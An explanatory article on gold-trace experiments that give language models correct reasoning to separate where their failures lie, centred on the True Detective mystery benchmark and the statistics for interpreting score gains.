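# Giving Language Models the Correct Reasoning: What Gold-Standard Traces Reveal About Where They Fail

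## What does it mean to give a model the correct reasoning?

A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Researchers usually measure how well a model reasons by the share of questions it answers correctly on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. They cannot tell from this score whether a wrong answer came from, for example, an overlooked fact or a calculation error. One way to separate such causes is to do part of the work for the model and see which errors remain. In the fullest version of this experiment, researchers give the model a complete and correct line of reasoning along with the question.

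Suppose a benchmark contains the following item, invented for illustration:

> Museum notice: Open daily from 9:30 to 17:00. On public holidays we close two hours early. Last entry is 45 minutes before closing.
>
> Town calendar: Monday 6 May, public holiday.
>
> Question: What is the latest time a visitor can enter the museum on Monday 6 May?

The museum closes at 15:00 that day, so the correct answer is 14:15. A researcher can test a model on the item under three conditions that differ only in the prompt, the text the model receives.

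With the question alone, the prompt contains the item and a request for an immediate answer. Suppose the model replies "16:15".

In the chain-of-thought condition, the prompt also contains an instruction such as "Let's think step by step", and the model writes intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought, before its final answer. The model might then give a longer but still incorrect reply: "The museum closes at 17:00, and last entry is 45 minutes before closing, so the answer is 16:15."

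In the third condition, the researcher supplies the reasoning: "6 May is a public holiday, so the museum closes two hours early, at 15:00. Last entry is 45 minutes before that." The model only has to give the final answer, which here takes one subtraction. This text is a gold trace, which is reasoning for that specific question that the researcher accepts as correct. Some papers call it a gold rationale or a golden chain of thought. In *True Detective*, Del and Fishel (2022) ran all three conditions on short detective mysteries, using the mystery writers' own solutions as gold traces.

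A little notation makes the difference exact. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, describe a model as a probability distribution over responses. The researcher wraps a question *q* in instructions, draws a response from the model, and runs an extraction step that picks the answer *a* out of the response. When the model reasons first, the response contains a reasoning text *r* followed by the answer, and the chance of a given answer is

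*p*(*a* | *q*) = Σ *p*(*r* | *q*) · *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*),

where the sum runs over every reasoning text the model might write. The factor *p*(*r* | *q*) describes how the model produces reasoning, and *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*) how it gets from reasoning to an answer. A gold trace *g* takes the place of *r*, so the experiment measures *p*(*a* | *q*, *g*) alone. A low score under this condition points to trouble in using reasoning, however good or bad the model is at producing it.

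Del and Fishel call their gold-trace test an ablation study, though "substitution" would be more exact. In AI research, ablation first meant removing a component from a system to see how much worse the system performs. A gold trace makes the prompt longer, but it replaces the model's own reasoning with text from the researcher. Current usage is wide enough to cover this. In *AblationBench*, Abramovich and Chechik (2025) collected 230 ablations from 83 machine-learning papers and found that 59% modified a component while 41% removed one. Because the gold trace is better than the reasoning it replaces, the researcher looks for a gain in the score, whereas most ablations look for a loss.

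The broader term "oracle condition" covers any test in which the model receives correct information that it would normally have to find or produce. A gold trace provides much more of this information than many oracle experiments do.

### Where an answer can go wrong

In the museum example, the model answered 16:15 twice, but we cannot tell from that answer which mistake it made. The model may have missed the calendar entry, or it may have noticed the holiday and assumed that early closing does not change the last entry time. Naming the stages at which an answer can fail helps to tell such cases apart.

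- Retrieval: the model overlooks the calendar, treats 6 May as an ordinary Monday and answers 16:15.
- Comprehension: it misreads "close two hours early" as "close at two" and answers 13:15.
- Inference: it has understood both documents but does not conclude that earlier closing brings last entry forward as well, and answers 16:15.
- Execution: it correctly sets out to take two hours and then 45 minutes from 17:00, miscalculates, and answers 14:45.
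- Stating the answer: it works out 14:15 and then gives 15:00, the closing time, as its final answer.

Retrieval here includes finding the missing fact in a document collection, in a long prompt, or in the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it knows from training. If the item had no calendar, the model would already have to know that 6 May was a holiday. Failures in stating the answer include errors of form alone. A model that writes "quarter past two" has solved the problem, but a scoring program that accepts only "14:15" will mark it wrong.

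Researchers draw these boundaries in different places. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) presents a method for repairing systems that search for documents before they answer. A diagnosing model first checks whether the answer is right in substance and wrong only in form. If the answer is wrong in substance, the model checks whether the collected evidence was sufficient. If it was, the fault counts as a reasoning error, even if the system misinterpreted a retrieved fact. Reading "two hours early" as "at two" would be a reasoning error under this scheme but a comprehension failure under the list above. *Doctor-RAG* also separates retrieval failures caused by the search tool from those caused by the system's own reasoning, as when a model doesn't look for a calendar because it hasn't considered whether 6 May is a holiday.

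*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), a benchmark built to separate retrieval from reasoning, classifies errors differently. Its labels are missing core concepts, errors in understanding or using core concepts, errors in the reasoning process, and numerical or formal errors. The second label combines misunderstanding a concept with misapplying it, which the list above would separate into comprehension and inference errors. A grader may also attach two labels to one answer, which is sensible because mistakes often occur together.

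Some failures are hard to classify under any scheme. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tests models on clinical questions that standard guidelines do not cover, and includes an oracle condition in which the model receives the relevant case report. Models still made many errors in this condition. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude models, more than 40% of these errors came from performing a different task from the one in the question, such as combining several treatments when the question called for a specific action. The model may have understood the report. The diagnosis depends on whether one classifies the error as a failure to comprehend the question or a failure in stating the answer.

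The stages are better understood as a way of sorting errors than as separate operations inside the model, so error shares from two studies are comparable only if both sorted errors by the same rules. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) tests systems that do run the stages separately. It compares two ways of dividing the work on the same 120 problems, one with four stages (extract, set up, compute, format) and one with three (understand, solve, answer). With no fault introduced, the four-stage version scored lowest of the four arrangements tested on two of the underlying models, below a single direct call to the model, but it scored highest on Microsoft's Phi-4. If the work had one natural division, the results would probably be more consistent across models.

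### What a researcher can supply

A gold trace covers nearly all the work, so researchers often supply something smaller. The table below applies the main options to the museum question. In the evidence row, we assume the model would normally have to search the town's website for the two documents.

| Material | In the museum example | Work left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence passages | The notice and the calendar entry | Understanding them, reasoning, calculating |
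| List of concepts | "Holiday opening hours; last entry depends on closing time" | Finding the facts and applying the concepts to them |
| Plan or algorithm | "Check whether the day is a holiday, find the closing time, subtract 45 minutes" | Looking up the facts and carrying out each step |
| Partial trace | "6 May is a public holiday, so..." | Continuing the argument to the end |
| Full trace | The whole argument | A final step, or just repeating the answer |

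The last row covers two different experiments, depending on whether the gold trace states the answer. The trace given earlier stops one subtraction short of it. If the trace had included "14:15", the model could have copied the time without following the reasoning. This is called answer leakage, and many human-written solutions have it because people usually state the answer when they explain how to reach it.

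Each of these materials affects more than one stage. Evidence passages spare the model a search, but they also hint at the argument by showing which documents matter. The plan in the table includes a check for a holiday, so it would prevent the retrieval failure described above even though it contains no facts about 6 May. Sprague and colleagues separate planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, from execution, such as solving them. That distinction is fairly clear in mathematics, but a good plan for answering a question about opening hours already contains much of the inference.

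All of this material concerns the question the model has to answer. Few-shot prompting also puts correct reasoning into the prompt, but it does so by starting with a few worked examples that solve other questions. Before the museum item, for instance, the prompt might show that a library which closes at 18:00 and stops lending 20 minutes earlier makes its last loan at 17:40. The example shows the model how to lay out an answer and perhaps suggests a method. It contains nothing about the museum or the holiday, so the model still has to solve the problem.

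Gold traces and few-shot examples are easy to confuse because the same text can serve as either. Del and Fishel point out that their mystery solutions could be gold traces for their own mysteries and few-shot examples for others. The practical difference seems to be large. Sprague and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompts with worked examples performed about as well as prompts without them. So if a gold trace raises a comparable model's score by a wide margin, the gain is unlikely to come merely from showing the model what reasoning looks like. The distinction weakens when an example closely resembles the test question, since the example may then supply the whole method, much as a plan would.

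### Origin in pipeline experiments

The idea of replacing one part of the work with a correct version is older than large language models. Language-processing systems used to consist of separate programs arranged in a pipeline, each working on the output of the one before. A system for identifying who did what to whom in a sentence would split the text into words, tag each word as a noun, verb and so on, parse the sentence into its grammatical structure, and then assign the roles. Resnik and Lin (2010), in *Evaluation of NLP Systems*, describe two ways to test the parser in such a pipeline. In an end-to-end evaluation, the researcher feeds it the output of a real tagger, mistakes included. In a component evaluation, the researcher feeds it "gold standard" tags from a human annotator, which isolates the parser from the tagger's errors. Resnik and Lin add that the researcher can also degrade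 the human tags by controlled amounts to learn how sensitive the parser is to bad input.

An early quantitative example is *The Necessity of Parsing for Predicate Argument Recognition* (2002), in which Gildea and Palmer measured how much an automatic parser's mistakes hurt the performance of a program that assigns roles to the phrases in a sentence. In "He ate some pancakes", such a program should mark "He" as the eater and "some pancakes" as the thing eaten. Earlier work had used sentences that had no hand-made parses, so nobody could directly measure how many of the errors came from the parser. Gildea and Palmer used newspaper sentences with human-checked parses, and ran the program on both those parses and the automatic ones.

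When the program was given the phrases that needed a role, human-checked parses raised its accuracy from 79.2% to 82.8%. The gain was much larger when it also had to find the phrases. Precision, the share of its labels that were right, rose from 57.7% to 71.1%, and recall, the share of the true roles that it found, rose from 50.0% to 64.4%. Parsing errors therefore mattered mostly for finding phrases. But more than a quarter of the labels were still wrong with human-checked parses, and parser errors can't explain those mistakes. Some of the remaining errors came from a lack of training data. When verbs with few training examples were excluded, recall with human-checked parses was 71.7%.

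Another way to locate faults is to inspect each intermediate output. Moldovan, Paşca and colleagues, in *Performance Issues and Error Analysis in an Open-Domain Question Answering System*, did this in 2003 for a ten-module pipeline, attributing each failure to the earliest module that prevented a correct answer. The module that identified the type of answer needed caused 36.4% of the errors. When asked in what area of the world the Six Day War was fought, for example, the system took "area" to mean a measurement and returned quantities. Another 25.7% of the errors came from failing to add related words to the search, such as "homicide" for "murder". However, the earliest fault hides any later ones. If the system looks for a quantity, we can't tell whether it would have ranked places correctly. Supplying the correct answer type by hand and running the remaining modules would show that.

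Pipelines also gave researchers reason to doubt that a component's quality predicts its effect on the final result. Resnik and Lin note that errors can multiply down a chain, so good components can produce poor output together. They also describe systems that searched foreign-language documents about as well as others searched within one language, even though their translation was little better than word for word. These systems worked because documents and queries repeat the same ideas in different words. Researchers have to test the whole system to learn which effect is occurring.

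When a language model answers the museum question, a gold trace replaces the text the model would write between the question and the answer. This is only loosely similar to replacing the output of a tagger or parser in a pipeline. In a strict pipeline, a later program works only from the earlier program's output. A language model given a gold trace still has the notice, the calendar and the question in its prompt, and it can work from those instead.

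## What happens when a model is handed the complete solution?

Del and Fishel could run a gold-trace experiment on detective mysteries without writing any traces, because the mystery writers had already explained each solution in prose. They published the first version of *True Detective* in December 2022 and later added GPT-4. The models are old, so their scores aren't a guide to current systems. But the design is a clear example of supplying a complete solution, and the doubts about it apply to newer models too.

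### The True Detective experiment

The 191 mysteries come from 5 Minute Mystery, a website where readers try to solve short detective stories by professional and aspiring authors. The stories average about 1,200 words and are written for a sixth- to eighth-grade reading level, roughly ages 11 to 14. They typically end with a character announcing that they know who did it, and the reader picks the culprit from a list. In a few, the reader identifies a place or a missing person instead. Of the mysteries, 160 have four options, 30 have five and one has three, so a random guess is right about 24% of the time.

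Del and Fishel also took a human baseline from the website's records. Each mystery had nearly 2,000 attempts on average, counting only each person's first, and the average solve rate was 47%. The ten best solvers got 80 to 90% right.

The authors' solutions, which Del and Fishel call "golden CoTs" (chains of thought), average 265 words. In them, a character explains the case to the others.

All three conditions were zero-shot, meaning the prompts contained no worked examples. Every prompt began with an instruction, the title, the list of suspects and the story, and ended with the words "Final answer:". The chain-of-thought prompt added "Let's think step by step", and the gold-trace prompt added the author's solution instead. A model that received the solution had to answer without first writing anything about it.

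Del and Fishel tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3.5. The older version, labelled FeedME, was trained on human-written instructions and sample outputs. The newer one, labelled PPO, was also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers a model towards outputs people prefer.

| Solver | Immediate answer | Own reasoning first | Author's solution supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
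| Random guess | 24% | – | – |
| Average human | – | 47% | – |
| Top ten humans | – | 80–90% | – |
| GPT-3.5 (FeedME) | 28% | 26% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 (PPO) | 26% | 29% | 63% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 38% | 83% |

Without the solutions, both GPT-3.5 models stayed close to chance even when they reasoned first. GPT-4 did no better when it had to answer immediately, but reached 38% when it reasoned first. With the solutions, GPT-4 scored in the range of the best human solvers, who had no solutions to read.

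Del and Fishel concluded that GPT-3.5 cannot form the correct theory of the crime and also struggles with the final inference when it has all the information. Even the better version of GPT-3.5 missed 37% of the mysteries when its prompt included the solution. GPT-4 seemed to struggle mostly with forming the theory.

Providing the solutions also revealed differences between models that scored similarly without them. The two GPT-3.5 versions were within three points of each other without a solution and 17 points apart with one. All three models were practically tied when they had to answer immediately. On a benchmark this hard, the ordinary score barely indicates how well a model can use a correct argument.

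### What a solution contains

Whether Del and Fishel's interpretation is right depends on what the solutions reveal. They print one mystery in full, *The Easter Egg Mystery*, with its solution. Karen hides a golden egg behind an old oak in the far left corner of a field, and five children hunt for eggs. Cole keeps to the shrubbery in the middle, Rachel searches a rock pile to the right of it, and Justin spends the whole hunt in the far right corner. Anna finds few eggs and then stays close to Karla, another mother. The reader must infer where Lizzie was from a remark by Karla, who had run over to warn her about dead branches on the oak. About 61% of readers solved the mystery.

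In the solution, Karen goes through the children one by one. She places Cole, Rachel and Justin away from the oak, rules out Anna because she had so few eggs, and recalls the warning about the branches. Karen then tells Lizzie that she must be the one with the egg, and Lizzie gives it to Anna.

A model with this text in its prompt no longer has to find the relevant facts in the story, link them into an argument by elimination, or draw the conclusion, because Karen states it. The last scene also adds evidence that is missing from the story, since a child who gives away the golden egg must have had it. A model could answer correctly from that scene alone.

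A solution can leak the answer and still require some careful reading. In this example, the solution mentions Anna by name five times and Lizzie four times, and Anna goes home with the egg. A model that picked the most frequent name, or the final owner, would wrongly choose Anna.

Del and Fishel's diagnosis of GPT-3.5 depends on how many of the 191 solutions name the culprit, which they do not report. If nearly all of them do, the better GPT-3.5 model missed an answer written in its prompt in roughly 70 mysteries, which would be a failure of reading or of following the instruction more than of inference. If many solutions only lay out the clues, the diagnosis is more plausible.

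The format may also explain some of the errors. Without the solution, GPT-4 scored 11 points higher when it reasoned before answering. With the solution, it might have scored above 83% if it had been allowed to reason first, and GPT-3.5 might also have improved, but the experiment did not test this.

Del and Fishel acknowledge that some puzzles may be ill-defined or unreasonably complicated, given that the average reader solves fewer than half and GPT-4 misses 17% even with the solution. We think bad puzzles would mostly distort the measured gain from providing the solution. If a story supports two suspects equally well, even a perfect reasoner has to guess which one the author had in mind unless it can read the solution. Such a puzzle adds to the gain although no reasoning ability was missing. Bad puzzles are a weaker explanation for the errors that remain once the model has the solution,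 unless the solution is itself confusing or conflicts with the answer key.

Finally, the published scores are totals, so they don't show which answers changed. GPT-4 solved about 73 of the 191 mysteries with its own reasoning and about 159 when given the solutions, a net gain of 86. The solutions may have corrected 86 wrong answers and done no harm, or they may have corrected 118 while GPT-4 lost 32 it had previously got right. Some of the original 73 were probably lucky guesses, which complicates the comparison further.

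Del and Fishel found that the mysteries GPT-4 solved with its own reasoning tended to be ones that people also found easy, and that story length made no clear difference. They report no such analysis for the mysteries GPT-4 missed with the solution in its prompt, which might have shown whether it failed because the puzzles were hard or because the solutions were unclear.

### Earlier experiments with human explanations

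Researchers had already given human explanations to smaller models that they trained for the purpose. In two of these experiments, they also ran a test that *True Detective* lacks, in which they removed the question and kept the explanation.

In *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), the task is to decide whether the first of two sentences entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts a sentence about an adult walking away empty-handed. Crowd workers saw each pair with its correct label and explained the label in their own words. For this pair, the explanation was that holding a stick involves using one's hands.

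A classifier given only the sentence pair chose the right label 84.0% of the time, while another given only the human-written explanation was right 96.8% of the time. Camburu and colleagues had expected something like this, because a reader can usually tell which label an explanation supports. The second classifier therefore had little need to work out how the sentences were related.

They also trained a model to write explanations and passed these to the explanation-only classifier, which reached at most 81.7% accuracy. The three results, 84% for a direct answer, 82% with machine-written explanations and 97% with human ones, roughly anticipate the three conditions in *True Detective*. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they rated only about 64% of the best model's explanations correct, so the classifier must often have found the right label in a faulty or incomplete explanation.

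*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment on multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Crowd workers wrote the explanations, called CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), and again knew the correct answer when they wrote. The model was BERT, which researchers commonly adapted to classification tasks at the time.

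| Material given to BERT in training and testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question and options | 63.8% |
| The same, plus words that workers highlighted in the question | 70.0% |
| The same, plus machine-written explanations | 72.6% |
| The same, plus human explanations | 89.8% |
| Options and human explanations, without the question | 84.5% |

Most of the benefit survived when BERT could not see the question at all, which is less surprising given that 58% of the explanations contain the correct answer. Rajani and colleagues call the comparison unfair because the workers had access to the correct answer, and they present the 89.8% only as an upper bound. The machine-written explanations, which came from a model that did not have the answer, produced about a third of the gain. The highlighted words only mark what is relevant in the question and add no information to it, but they still raised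 the score by six points.

"Learn to Explain" (2022), which introduced ScienceQA, a benchmark of school science questions with written explanations, also gave GPT-3 those explanations to estimate an upper bound on its performance.

These results make it likely that leakage contributed to the gains in *True Detective*, but they don't show how much. The e-SNLI and CoS-E classifiers had trained on thousands of explanations and could learn which phrases reveal an answer. Del and Fishel's models received no examples of solutions, so they had to recognise the answer by reading.

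A later experiment gives some idea of how well models of that period could do this. *Piecing Together Clues* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) turned detective puzzles into DetectBench, 3,928 multiple-choice questions with much shorter stories. In runs from January 2024, models received either the key clues or the correct answer without an explanation. GPT-4 Turbo scored 56.5% unaided, 64.8% with the clues and 99.0% with the answer. The figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo were 33.0%, 34.9% and 94.5%.

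GPT-3.5 Turbo could evidently repeat an answer that was clearly marked as the answer. If the same was true of the GPT-3.5 models in *True Detective*, many of their errors came from solutions that did not state the answer plainly or that buried it in dialogue. This gives Del and Fishel's reading some support. The comparison is loose, though, because the model versions, puzzles and story lengths all differ.

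Weaker models failed even to repeat an answer they were given. The 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, scored 47.5% on DetectBench unaided and 47.9% with the answer in the prompt. Its errors when given the answer were not failures of inference. When Gu and colleagues added three worked examples to the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's score with the answer supplied fell from 99.0% to 77.6%. Even a strong model's remaining errors can therefore come from the layout of the prompt.

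### An experiment mistaken for a technique

A 2023 survey by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models*, later included the golden chain of thought among its "Advanced methodologies" for writing better prompts. It has its own heading there, alongside the "Let's think step by step" prompt and self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. The survey describes the golden chain of thought as an innovative approach and cites GPT-4's score of 83% with it, compared with 38% with ordinary chain of thought.

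A prompting technique has to be usable by someone who doesn't yet know the answer. Adding a fixed sentence to the prompt meets this condition, and so does asking the question several times. A golden chain of thought does not, because it requires a correct solution to the same question, and a user who already has one has no reason to ask the model.

Chen and colleagues partly concede this, and add that the need for a true solution limits the approach's contribution despite the high solve rate. We think this understates the problem. The 38% measures how well GPT-4 solves mysteries, while the 83% measures how well it uses a solution it is given. Comparing them as the results of two competing methods treats the experimenter's knowledge as an improvement in the prompt.

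Few-shot prompting looks similar to giving a model the complete solution, as does having one model answer from reasoning that another wrote. Both are legitimate techniques because the added text is available before anyone knows the answer to the new question.

### Later models on the same mysteries

Newer models solve more of these mysteries unaided. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of research on inferring explanations from evidence, includes a test on all 191 of them. The models had to reply with only the number of an option. GPT-4o scored 39.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 42.9%, still a little below the average human score.

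In November 2026, *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues) reported much higher scores on 50 of the mysteries. It tested eight models: GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini-3.8-Flash and six open-weight models with at most 31 billion parameters. The best score for a direct answer was 73.3%. Part of the difference may come from hidden reasoning, since the paper warns that a model may reason internally even when it writes no reasoning. Although a score on 50 mysteries is imprecise, this one is not far below what GPT-4 achieved with the solution in its prompt.

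Neither of these 2026 studies gave models the authors' solutions, so we can't tell from them whether newer models still make errors when they have one. A model that already solves 73% of problems could gain at most 27 points from being given solutions, so the error rate that remains would be more informative than the gain.

One case in *AbductionBench* suggests that a model can still fail at the last step. In a department store murder mystery, a customer is last seen alive at 10:36, returning to his dressing room. Another customer, Justin Tanner, enters the fitting room at 10:45, and the salesman sees him leaving the department at 11:04. GPT-5.6-Luna noted these times in its reasoning and correctly called Tanner a likely suspect, but then answered Ed Puckett, who had left the dressing room before 10:25.

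Salimi and colleagues conclude that the model had gathered the evidence but failed to commit to the conclusion, which resembles the earlier diagnosis of GPT-3.5. But the model's reasoning was far from settled, and included doubts about other suspects and a request for security footage that it could not see. A gold-trace run on this mystery could help separate the two explanations. If GPT-5.6-Luna chose Tanner when given the author's solution, its own unfinished reasoning would be the more likely cause of the error. If it still chose Puckett, the problem would be in getting from reasoning to an answer.

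Repeating the whole experiment with current models would require new material. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a newer detective benchmark, points out that the *True Detective* puzzles come from a public website, so the models' training data may include them. A model that had memorized the culprit would score well without being given the solution and improve little when given it, and a researcher could mistake this for skill at solving mysteries. Mysteries written after the models were trained, with unpublished solutions, would avoid the problem.

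## How are score differences turned into a diagnosis?

A gold-trace experiment measures each model's accuracy twice, once when the model writes its own reasoning (*Own*) and once when it receives the gold trace (*Gold*). Three other quantities follow from these two scores.

- Gain = *Gold* − *Own*
- Residual error = 1 − *Gold*
- Share of failures recovered = (*Gold* − *Own*) / (1 − *Own*)

For GPT-4 on the *True Detective* mysteries, *Own* was 0.38 and *Gold* was 0.83, so the gain was 0.45 and the residual error was 0.17. It had failed on 0.62 of the mysteries, so the solutions recovered about 73% of its failures (0.45 / 0.62). The table gives the same calculation for all three models that Del and Fishel tested.

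| Model | *Own* | *Gold* | Gain | Residual error | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (FeedME) | 26% | 46% | 20 points | 54% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 (PPO) | 29% | 63% | 34 points | 37% | 48% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 83% | 45 points | 17% | 73% |

The gain is a poor basis for comparing models because a model that already does well has little room to improve. Dividing the gain by the largest gain possible corrects for this. Physics teachers have long used the same formula, called the normalized gain, to compare classes that start from different levels. McKagan, Sayre and Madsen (2016), in *Normalized gain*, trace it to a 1998 study by Hake. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, apply the same idea to experiments that damage a model's reasoning, dividing the fall in the score by the largest fall possible. They warn that the ratio allows comparisons between models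 but not between different interventions. A 73% recovery with mystery solutions is therefore not equivalent to a 73% recovery with a list of clues.

The simplest diagnosis has problems, some of them statistical. It would divide every 100 mysteries into 38 that GPT-4 can solve, 45 that it fails for lack of correct reasoning, and 17 that it fails for some other reason.

### Guessing and sampling error

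A model that has no idea who did it will still be right some of the time. Suppose it knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance *c* of guessing correctly. Its accuracy is then *A* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, which rearranges to

*k* = (*A* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

With *c* = 0.24, GPT-4's score falls from 0.38 to about 0.18 with its own reasoning, and from 0.83 to about 0.78 with the solution. The two GPT-3.5 models drop to 0.03 and 0.07 with their own reasoning, so they solved almost nothing. GPT-4's residual error with the solution rises from 17% to 22%, because some lucky guesses had counted as solved mysteries. The share of failures recovered stays at 73%, since the correction divides both the gain and the failures by 0.76.

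The correction assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer picks at random. A model that can rule out two suspects would do better than chance, but mystery writers plant false suspects, so one that follows the obvious clues could do worse. Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Adjusting for guessing and applying a statistical test*, make the same assumption about students' exams and accept that it won't hold for every question. They suggest estimating the guessing rate from the answers where possible.

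The scores also depend on which mysteries were used, and the standard error estimates how much they would vary with a different set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score *A* as √(*A*(1 − *A*)/*n*) for *n* independent questions marked right or wrong. With 191 mysteries, the standard error is 3.5 points for GPT-4's 38% and 2.7 points for its 83%. The 95% confidence intervals, which extend about two standard errors either way, are roughly 31% to 45% and 78% to 88%.

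These errors are small next to a gain of 45 points, but they matter for the smaller differences in the table. The two GPT-3.5 models differ by three points when they use their own reasoning, and the standard error of that difference is over four points, assuming the scores are independent. When they are given the solutions, they differ by 17 points, which is more than three times the standard error, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

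The formula understates the standard error when several questions share a passage, because a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. On DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *True Detective* avoids this problem because it has one question per story, but many tests that supply evidence passages do not.

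### Gains and losses on individual questions

GPT-4 was tested twice on the same mysteries, so each mystery falls into one of four groups, depending on whether GPT-4 got it right or wrong in each test. The published totals give only a range for the size of each group.

| | Right with the solution | Wrong with the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Right with own reasoning | Retained: 41 to 73 | Lost: 0 to 32 |
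| Wrong with own reasoning | Gained: 86 to 118 | Never right: 0 to 32 |

The 73% recovery calculated above is exact only if GPT-4 lost none of its earlier successes. If it lost any, the true share is higher, and could be as high as 100%. McKagan and colleagues report the same criticism of the normalized gain in physics teaching, where it "implicitly assumes that losses are zero" although losses among students are fairly common.

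Some losses are lucky guesses that the model didn't repeat. If the solutions never did any real harm, the guessing formula implies that GPT-4 could not solve about 43 of the mysteries under either condition. It would guess right without the solution and wrong with it on about eight of these (43 × 0.24 × 0.76). Guessing could therefore explain eight losses, but 25 would suggest that some solutions misled the model. Smith and Wagner give formulas that correct every cell in this way. These formulas assume that the two guesses are independent, which is doubtful for a language model that tends to favour, for example, the first option on the list.

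McNemar's test uses the table to check whether a change in the score could be chance. It ignores the questions that were right both times or wrong both times, since these tell us nothing about a difference between the conditions. If the trace had no effect, the remaining questions should be about equally likely to be gains or losses. With *b* gains and *c* losses, the test statistic is

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*),

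and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With few changed answers it is better to calculate the exact probability, as for a series of coin tosses. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model scores, does this when fewer than 25 answers changed.

The same change in average score can be strong or weak evidence of a real effect, depending on how many answers improved and how many got worse. Suppose a hint raises a model's score on the 191 mysteries by ten answers, about five percentage points. With ten gains and no losses, the probability of a result at least that lopsided by chance is 0.002. With 30 gains and 20 losses, χ² is 1.6 and the probability is about 0.2. For GPT-4 with the full solutions, χ² is between 48 and 84, depending on the unpublished counts of gains and losses, so the improvement is almost certainly not due to chance. The test is more useful for smaller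 changes, such as the effect of adding clues alone.

A significant result still doesn't mean that the content of the added text made the difference. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions. GPT-4.1's average score on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro did not change, but its solve rate on individual questions rose or fell by an average of 4.3 points after a correction for sampling noise, and fell by about 20 points on the worst-affected tenth. The meaningless text raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score on a set of graduate-level science questions by 8.5 points. The effect tended to grow with length, and a mystery solution is much shorter, so the mere presence of extra text could account for a gain of five points but hardly for one of 45.

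Researchers can measure the remaining noise by running the same prompt twice. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), an analysis of how presentation affects models' answers, measures the effect of a wording change by how many more answers it changes than a simple repeat does. Researchers can also collect several answers per question under each condition and compare solve rates question by question. In an example from Miller where question difficulty is spread evenly, collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the score. More repeats could remove at most two-thirds of the original variance, because the rest comes from which questions are on the test.

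### From an effect to a diagnosis

When researchers supply a trace, they set the reasoning text themselves instead of observing what the model writes. Causal inference marks such an intervention with the word "do". Let *Y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *T* be the reasoning text. The score with the gold trace is then

E[*Y* | do(*T* = gold)],

the average of *Y* when the researcher sets *T* to the gold trace on every question. The gain is this quantity minus E[*Y*], the average when the model writes *T* itself. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, use the same notation to test whether a model's answers depend on its reasoning.

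The intervention gives the model a correct trace for every question, so it tests whether the model can use correct reasoning on hard questions as well as easy ones. Looking only at the questions where the model happened to reason correctly would take less work, but it would bias the result. Suppose a model writes correct reasoning for 40 questions out of 100 and answers 38 of those 40 correctly. The 40 are probably the easier questions, and the arguments for the other 60 may be longer and harder to follow, so the 95% success rate may not hold for all 100.

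The causal claim is strong as far as it goes: adding the authors' solutions to the prompt raised GPT-4's score by about 45 points. To say that GPT-4 had therefore been unable to form a theory of the crime requires a further assumption, which is that the stages of solving a mystery are separable and that replacing one leaves the others as they were. Under that assumption, the chance of success is a product:

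P(right) = P(finds the clues) × P(draws the inference, given the clues) × P(answers correctly, given the inference).

If we ignore guesses, giving GPT-4 the solution makes the first two factors equal to 1, so its score of 0.78 is the last factor. Without the solution, its score of 0.18 is the product of all three factors. The product of the first two is therefore 0.18 / 0.78, or about 0.24 using the unrounded scores.

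The experiment can't show how much finding clues and drawing inferences each contribute to this 0.24. GPT-4 might find the clues in 30% of the mysteries and draw the right inference in 80% of those, or find them in 80% and draw the right inference in 30% of those. The first would be mainly a retrieval problem and the second mainly an inference problem, but both produce the same two scores. A full solution supplies both the clues and the inference, usually with background knowledge. When it also names the culprit, the 0.78 partly measures whether GPT-4 can find a name in a text.

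The assumption that a task can gain a component without changing the others, known as pure insertion, is much older than language models. In the nineteenth century, Franciscus Donders measured how much longer people took to respond to a signal when they had to choose between responses, and attributed the extra time to choosing, as Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen describe in *Donders is dead* (2015). Brain-imaging researchers later subtracted one scan from another in the same way. *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996) criticised pure insertion and reported an experiment in which simple subtraction would have missed a connection between two components. A brain region's response to recognising objects changed strongly when people also had to retrieve the objects' names, although retrieving names did not activate the region by itself.

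Added text can change the later stages of a language model's work. Zhang and colleagues examined the questions on which the made-up words had a large effect on GPT-5.4. Where its score on MMLU-Pro questions fell, 62% of the new errors were calculation errors, even though the words contained no information about the questions. A gold trace might disturb a model's calculations in the same way, or it might improve them by setting out the numbers neatly. The experimenter would see only the combined effect.

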